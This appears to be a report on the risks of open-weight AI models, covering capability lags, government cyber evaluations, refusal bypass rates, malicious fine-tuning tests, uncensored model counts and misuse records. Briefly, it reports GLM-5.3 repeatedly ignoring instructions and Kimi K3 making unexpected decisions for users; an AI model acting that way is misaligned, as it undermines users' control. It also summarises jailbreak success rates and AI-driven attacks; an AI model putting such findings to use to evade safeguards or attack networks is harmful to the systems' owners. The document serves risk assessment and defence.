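Epoch AI's later tests, summarised in its *Open-weight models*, show longer lags. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. In October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of computer-security skills. Both tests are narrower than the ECI, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown.

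### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, runs its own tests. Like Epoch, it combines results from many tasks into one score. CAISI's scale works like chess ratings, in that a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(lead ÷ 400)

If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead will solve it about 91% of the time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was roughly level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

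These averages don't show the large differences between kinds of task. The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's report. Mythos Preview is a closed Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
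| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science questions, so those tests no longer distinguish them. GLM-5.2 falls well behind on the two hardest benchmarks. One is private and the other is public, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as secrecy. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

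*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only computer security. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks need only a general technical background, and the hardest usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

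AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 most closely matched came out before two others, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in April 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

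Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make many attempts with a weaker model for the price of one with a stronger model. Comparing models by release date does not account for this difference in cost.

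The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

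On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of testing and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular later tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the firm's strongest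 result for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

In a more realistic experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security repairs for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish these repairs in the program's code before users receive them as an update. The result weakens the assumption that open models help defenders at least as much as attackers, because in this case the attacker learned about the flaw from the defenders' repair.

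The table collects the main estimates of the lag. CAISI reports only which closed model GLM-5.2 resembled, so each lag in the CAISI rows for July is the time between the two models' releases.

| Tester and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
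| CAISI, via Digital Watch, tested April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

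Most of the 2026 estimates fall between four and eight months. AISI treats this as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the abilities of today's closed ones. In Commey's baseline, even skilled adversaries needed longer, about a year on average, to find a substitute. If open-weight models keep up their pace, withholding one model's weights would delay a well-equipped group by months. An amateur who cannot run a very large model would have to wait longer or use a hosted one.

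### How often models refuse

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared how 72 models respond to the same 270 harmful commands while controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. The researchers used a language model to generate the commands in nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. For each command, each model being tested had to choose among 11 robot actions or refuse. GPT-5.4 then judged the response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the researchers checked a sample of 45 judgements by hand.

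The median open-weight model broke at least one principle in 72.8% of its responses, compared with 23.7% for the median closed model. The models were less likely to refuse commands that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than openly destructive ones.

Apart from some older OpenAI models, the closed models came out in 2025 and 2026. The open-weight models date back to Meta's Llama 3 from 2024 and include some with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. Nakao and Takemoto found that size and release date were the main influences on safety among the open-weight models, so these factors probably explain part of the gap between the two groups.

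An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose large new models break the rules 25% of the time and small old ones 75% of the time, whether or not their weights are public. If 80% of the closed models are large and new but only 30% of the open ones are, the closed group will average 35% and the open group 60%, a 25-point gap that comes entirely from the choice of models.

The real gap probably also has other causes. The researchers tested closed models through their developers' services, which may filter requests, but ran the open-weight models themselves, without a host's protections. The sample also lacked Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models, so the median is weak evidence about the releases that now dominate the debate. A better comparison would match models by size and date, and test the closed ones with and without their filters.

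Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models given extra medical training with the general models they came from and found no significant overall improvement in safety. A standing reminder to behave responsibly helped the least safe models only modestly.

For its report on GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with computer attacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't state a bad motive. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

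This comparison also used different setups, with CAISI running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and testing the US models with the filters that ordinary customers get. It fairly reflects what each kind of user would encounter, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than US developers do. A model that carries out ExploitBench tasks, as GLM-5.2 does, can also help defenders such as Hugging Face, whose requests closed models had refused.

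Refusals hindered the other government tests even less. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the institute easily bypassed the refusals.

The harshest result comes from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells Claude and has publicly argued for mandatory testing, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, such a large difference is hard to attribute to bias alone, and the result agrees with the government findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

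Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. A person who runs GLM-5.3 at home gets only the last of these protections. Z.ai also publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of the weights. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, believed it was the first Chinese developer to do so.

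All of these tests used models as their developers released them, but people who have the weights can cheaply remove trained refusals, so a good score does not show what a determined user would get from a model. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Its researchers made harmful versions themselves, a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave one version access to a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on hacking competitions, which involve breaking into practice systems. OpenAI did not release either version.

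OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions the tests addressed. The first was whether an attacker could raise the larger gpt-oss model's capability in biology and chemistry, or in computer security, to "High", a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly raise the biological capabilities available in open models.

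OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold, even after training with the company's own advanced tools. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

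This test is stronger evidence than a refusal test because it doesn't rely on safeguards that a user can remove. If OpenAI, with its staff, computers and knowledge of the model, could not make it highly dangerous, a less capable attacker probably could not either. Comparing the model with other open models also gave OpenAI a measured estimate of marginal risk to use in its decision.

But the test covered only two areas and the methods available in 2025. Someone may later find a better way to train gpt-oss or combine it with better tools. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it wanted to publish the model. Outsiders could check some of this, but only after OpenAI had published the weights.

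The result was reassuring largely because gpt-oss was not a frontier model. The larger version scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.3 for o3 and 145.8 for a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had released eleven days before gpt-oss. A developer releasing the weights of a frontier model could not rely on a comparison with stronger existing models.

The second question also becomes easier to pass as other developers publish more capable open models. By April 2026 the model to compare against was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, so a new model could have been far more capable than gpt-oss without advancing the open frontier. The first question therefore matters more over time, because its threshold is fixed.

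Testing before release is harder for outsiders. UK AISI and CAISI had only a week between Kimi K3's launch and their report, and they ran only a selected set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their report measured what Kimi K3 could do as it stood, but did not examine what a malicious version could do. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the planned date for releasing the weights.

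### Making open weights safer

If people can train refusals out of a model, one answer is to keep it from learning the dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering material related to biological threats out of the data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them to try to restore the missing knowledge.

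The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens of text. They resisted all but one kind of attack better than the alternatives did. The exception, which interferes with a model's internal calculations instead of its weights, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice test questions but not on those in another format.

The filtered models also did not recover the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on harmless encyclopaedia text. Some alternatives to filtering are applied after pretraining and disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Harmless training weakened these protections. Most people who fine-tune a model have no wish to make it dangerous, but they could remove such a protection by accident. Combining filtering with these protections gave the strongest result.

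A developer has to filter training data before the most expensive stage of training, so filtering can't help with models that people have already downloaded. A filtered model may still be able to use dangerous information that a user pastes in or that it finds online. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can leave out specialised biology without affecting most users much, but the knowledge needed to attack a program is much the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair one.

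Sexual content would probably be difficult to filter as well. Removing it thoroughly would also remove much literature and health information. A hobbyist who wanted to restore the sexual content could collect 300 million tokens of fiction, roughly 2,500 novels, more easily than an attacker could collect specialised work on dangerous viruses.

AE Studio, a US technology company, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to keep a model's dangerous knowledge in parts that the developer can remove. A developer could then publish the model without those parts and offer the complete version to approved researchers through a hosted service. This would avoid training two models and would fit the proposals for vetted access. The removable parts must contain all the dangerous knowledge, because traces left elsewhere could help an attacker rebuild it. A fine-tuning attack like the one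 in *Deep Ignorance* would be a suitable test.

AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety, but several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination. Even a partial method can turn misuse from an afternoon's work into a serious training project. That would stop many amateurs, who have the most to gain from a dangerous release, but not a government with its own laboratories.

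## Records of misuse

Laboratory tests measure what people could do with a model. To find out what people have done, researchers count altered models on public sites, investigators examine attacks and illegal images, and providers of closed models search their own logs. No single one of these records can show that open weights add harm, because that requires establishing that harm occurred, that the person responsible used an open-weight model, and that they could not have done much the same without it.

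### Models with refusals removed

Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models that people have altered so that they rarely refuse requests, usually under the label "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts those published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched the site for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified 30% as false matches. Most of the rest were either original altered models (3,471) or redistributions (8,164), which are repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

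A year earlier, Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 such repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) by searching names, tags and descriptions. Keywords such as "uncensored" are good signs that someone has removed a model's refusals, but others, such as "roleplay" and "unlock", are weaker, so the total probably includes models whose makers only wanted better fiction. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, say the biggest barrier to studying these models is finding them at scale. They used a small set of examples to train software to recognise altered models, and it identified 11,000, according to 10a Labs. The three studies used different methods and definitions, so their totals don't show a trend.

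Sokhansanj also tested whether the models match their labels, by sending 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The requests covered subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered models with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes a lower figure for the altered models, 74.1%, from Sokhansanj's preprint. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

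The difference is large enough to show that the alterations usually work. But Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family when choosing the 20 to test, so the 80% figure may not hold for the other 8,588 repositories. The test also measured only whether a model answered, not whether the answer would help anyone commit a crime.

Most of these models are far from the frontier. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories held models with three to eight billion parameters, well under 1% of the size of Kimi K3. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The company attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found no sign that people who alter models prefer Chinese ones because they are Chinese.

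### From a download to a harmful use

By September 2025, the models in Sokhansanj's collection together had at least 43.1 million downloads. By comparison, a single unaltered Qwen model with seven billion parameters had 38.4 million. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again for each new server, while a company that hosts a model can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

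Hosted uncensored models were rare in 2025. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Venice.ai, an exception, sells access to both uncensored and mainstream models and commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model.

Even an exact count of users would not show what they did, because a novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster can all download the same file. To get closer to actual use, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. Another 92, under 6%, were for sexual role-play or stories.

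10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These included hacking and fraud tools, but also applications for producing content that depends on the absence of safeguards, which is a much looser test. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. The company called the remaining 75% ambiguous because they had both lawful and harmful uses. A published application may also have no users. The whole collection had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or roughly seven per application.

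In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models, according to WYSU (2026). One of them, Andy Ogles, was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", though anyone can download it from Hugging Face or GitHub. The demonstration is good evidence of what altered models will produce, but WYSU notes that it is hard to get a full picture of how people use them at home.

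### What takedowns achieve

Redistribution makes an altered model difficult to remove. Originals in the 10a Labs study had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies stay online. Hugging Face also has no control over copies on Ollama, a separate service for running models at home.

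10a Labs concludes that removing original models does little to reduce availability. It identifies redistributors as the bottleneck in the supply, because three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of that account's 936 redistributions persist elsewhere, but does not report how many. As long as the originals remain public, other people could also repackage them.

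Producers published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. Over the whole period, 61% of producers published only one model, so a site trying to stop them would have to act against hundreds of separate accounts.

However, the company's data suggest that making altered models harder to find would have some effect. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, while Ollama was making such models easier to install and months before the surge in new models. If convenience drives use, a takedown could deter many casual users, as a removable safeguard could, even if determined users still find a copy.

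### Child sexual abuse images

The most direct link between open weights and actual harm involves images of child sexual abuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating such images with AI. The update is a review of existing research, and its advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries.

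Image models are well suited to this kind of misuse. They tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so people commonly alter them and run them on their own machines, as Sokhansanj notes. The offender also needs only the model's output, because creating an abusive image is itself a serious crime, whereas someone who gets instructions for a weapon still has to build it.

Unlike most of the others, this record also does not depend on logs kept by the company behind the model. Offenders share the images, so police and hotlines such as the UK's Internet Watch Foundation can find them. Identifying the model that made a particular image is harder, but investigators can examine an offender's computer or read the advice that offenders exchange.

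The finding by Bengio and colleagues fits Kapoor and colleagues' earlier judgement about sexual images made without consent, and together they make a strong case that open image models have added harm. The fact that open models are the most common tool does not by itself prove a high marginal risk, since some offenders might otherwise have used a closed service. However, closed image generators can block requests and report the people who make them, although these protections sometimes fail, as when xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

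But this conclusion does not extend to frontier language models, because the danger here comes from fairly small image models that offenders already have. Withholding the weights of a large new language model would not take those tools away.

### Attacks on computer networks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in attacks that used AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the rise to September. The attackers used programs, originally written for authorised practice attacks, that let an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that, according to NCSC, attackers combined these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

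Resellers of this kind sell unauthorised access to hosted models, which may well be closed. The agency's phrase therefore covers both kinds of release and does not show how many attacks involved each. The agency also said that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The models made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Lower costs count towards marginal risk even without a new kind of attack, because they let the same people attack more targets.

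The timing doesn't show what caused the increase in attacks either. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of security patches over the summer but no comparable rise in attacks. The increase therefore became clear only in the autumn, soon after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, its most capable open model for hacking. But Artex, the attack program that the NCSC said was getting the most attention, had also come out in August.

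Artex is a tool that works with any language model, open or closed, and directs it through the stages of a cyberattack. In November the FBI warned that criminals and governments were using Artex widely and that some break-ins took under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The warning, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Nobody can attribute these attacks to an open-weight model without knowing which model the attackers connected to Artex.

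The program's developer removed it from GitHub in October, after reports of its misuse. Copies and a commercial version kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Ordinary open-source software, like model weights, is therefore hard to recall once released.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, said that many attackers did well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in how database requests were handled.

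Loui's account is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they needed the weights to be public. Loui said that, in the worst case, an attacker whose request fails can start a new session and try again. That doesn't require access to the weights, and DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service. For some of these attackers, weak safeguards and low prices may have mattered more than the ability to download the model.

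Attackers still have good reasons to want the weights. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that improving open-weight models were giving criminals more options outside monitored services. It also described underground markets that sell custom models, AI hacking services and models with their safeguards bypassed. A criminal who can't run or alter a model can therefore pay someone else to do it.

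None of these records includes attacks that open models helped to stop or investigate, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, adds that some closed providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attack methods find it much harder to get. Open models give those academics another option. A tally of misuse leaves out these benefits, so it can estimate only the harms of publishing weights.

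### What closed providers find

Closed providers publish much more detailed accounts of misuse. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names.

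OpenAI could also judge how well the campaigns had worked. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. Both groups combined ChatGPT with older methods such as false identities, so even here it is hard to tell how much the model added.

A closed provider can link a request to an account, and that account to others that behave similarly. If the same operators had run a model on their own computers, outsiders could still have found the articles and the fake journalists, but they would have had much more trouble proving that the operators used AI or identifying the model.

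Anthropic also publishes reports on the misuse of its models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says Anthropic found evidence that AI lets low-skilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones. The firm warns that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, the reports understate what the most capable attackers do.

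The number of cases a provider reports depends partly on how hard it looks and how much it chooses to publish. A company with a large investigations team will uncover more misuse than one that rarely checks, and may look worse as a result. Providers can also overcount by treating legitimate security work as misuse.

### Why raw counts cannot rank open and closed models

The records are therefore subject to detection bias, meaning that some kinds of misuse are much more likely than others to be noticed. The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

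recorded cases = actual cases × share detected

A company that hosts a model, open or closed, may have logs it can search for misuse. When users run a model themselves, a victim, the police or a researcher has to discover the misuse some other way and identify the model.

As an invented example, suppose that in one year there are 400 recorded cases of misuse on closed services and 50 with self-run models. Suppose also that investigators believe 40% of the misuse on closed services comes to light, but don't know the share for self-run models.

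| Share of self-run misuse detected | Actual cases, closed services | Actual cases, self-run models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Both rows have the same recorded cases, but closed services have twice as much misuse as self-run models in the first row and less than half as much in the second. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real detection rates, so a longer list of cases from closed providers is not evidence that closed models cause more harm. The lack of logs also doesn't prove that a lot of misuse is hidden on home computers.

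Misuse rates also depend on the number of users. If closed services have 100 million users and five million people run models themselves, the first row gives 10 cases per million users for closed services and 100 per million for self-run models, so self-run models have ten times the rate despite having half as many cases. But a high rate would not show that open weights cause misuse, because people who already intend harm have a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. If self-run models were unavailable, some of those people would give up and others would go to a reseller or trick a closed model.

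To compare open-weight and closed models fairly, investigators could take a random sample of attacks, frauds and abuse images, and record which model the offender used in each case, where it ran and whether anyone had altered it. Computers seized by the police would be particularly useful because they may contain model files and conversations that no provider saw. The sample would still miss offenders who are never caught, but it would not depend on which companies keep logs.

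Detection on closed services is easier to measure. Testers could open ordinary accounts, carry out staged misuse approved by the provider's management, and count how often the provider's investigators noticed. Providers would also have to report how many accounts they had examined, so that outsiders could tell whether a rise in detected cases came from more misuse or more investigation.

Marginal risk is the hardest part to measure. Investigators could study it by tracking a group's attacks after a closed provider bans it, to see whether the group stops, slows down or carries on with an open model. Researchers could also compare attacks before and after a more capable open model is released. If open weights add harm, attacks should increase, particularly the kinds that earlier open models could not carry out. They would need to compare several releases, because a single one can coincide with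 something else, as GLM-5.3 did with Artex.

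## Competition from Chinese open-weight models

The added harm from a release depends on what other developers have already published, and since early 2025 the most capable open weights have usually come from China. If an American company withholds a model, people may use a Chinese one instead.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Before 2025, developers building on open weights often started with Meta's Llama models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also explained its training method, which was to give the model problems whose answers a program could check and reward correct attempts. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good AI still needed so many of its chips.

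Other Chinese developers followed. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, in July 2025. Chen described it as part of a broader move towards open releases in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Meta had meanwhile released a closed model and did not return to open weights until August.

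Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the size of the download supports that figure. K3 stores most of its weights in four bits (half a byte) each, so 2.8 trillion should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and parts stored at higher precision would account for the difference.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process any one token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at once. K3 needs much less computing per token than its total size suggests, but the hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory.

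The model card also compares K3 with closed models on dozens of benchmarks. The table gives some of the percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming jobs | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
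| FrontierSWE | Difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself and often used its own agent software, Kimi Code, for K3. This doesn't seem to have raised K3's scores much. On one programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5% with Kimi Code and 67.3% with the leaderboard's standard software. The closed models' safeguards probably made more difference. Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may explain its low score there. In Moonshot's in-house coding test, a security filter stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of 80 tasks. K3's results therefore partly reflect how rarely it refuses requests, which is an advantage for customers whose lawful work triggers a closed model's filters.

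Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience, and that the model sometimes made unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. By the time its weights came out, K3 had slipped from third to fourth on the independent Artificial Analysis index, though it had topped a web development leaderboard, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

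The licence terms tightened as the models improved. K2 used the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which required very large products to display the model's name. K3's licence added a separate agreement for big hosting companies, and Willison noted that the company no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence.

Moonshot released an upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights in early November. It has the same number of parameters as K3 but was trained with far more reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that DeepSeek used for R1. Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the top.

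Moonshot also says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the original K3 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. Moonshot applied the marginal-risk argument by keeping its model slightly below a rival's open model, but the released version was still far more capable of hacking than anything Moonshot had published before.

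### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Moonshot's stated aim is to speed up the spread of advanced AI and support research. It also has several commercial reasons.

The main reason for Chinese developers to release weights is to reach users abroad. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send customer records to a server in Beijing, but they can download a Chinese model and run it on their own servers without signing a contract. The developer earns nothing directly from these users, but it can gain a reputation that brings customers to its paid service. The K3 licence also lets its developer charge the larger hosts.

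Publishing weights can also build loyalty among developers. A team that has fine-tuned Kimi and built its tests and tools around it has a reason to choose the next version. Moonshot encourages this by contributing code to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The loyalty may not be strong, though, because many companies use several models at once and can replace most of them quickly.

Limited computing power is another likely reason Chinese companies release their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of K3's launch because demand exceeded its capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but other companies can run an open model on their own hardware. Seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights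 came out. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so Chinese customers can run the model without Nvidia chips.

The Chinese government encourages open releases too. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) report that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) also promoted K3 to foreign readers two days after its launch.

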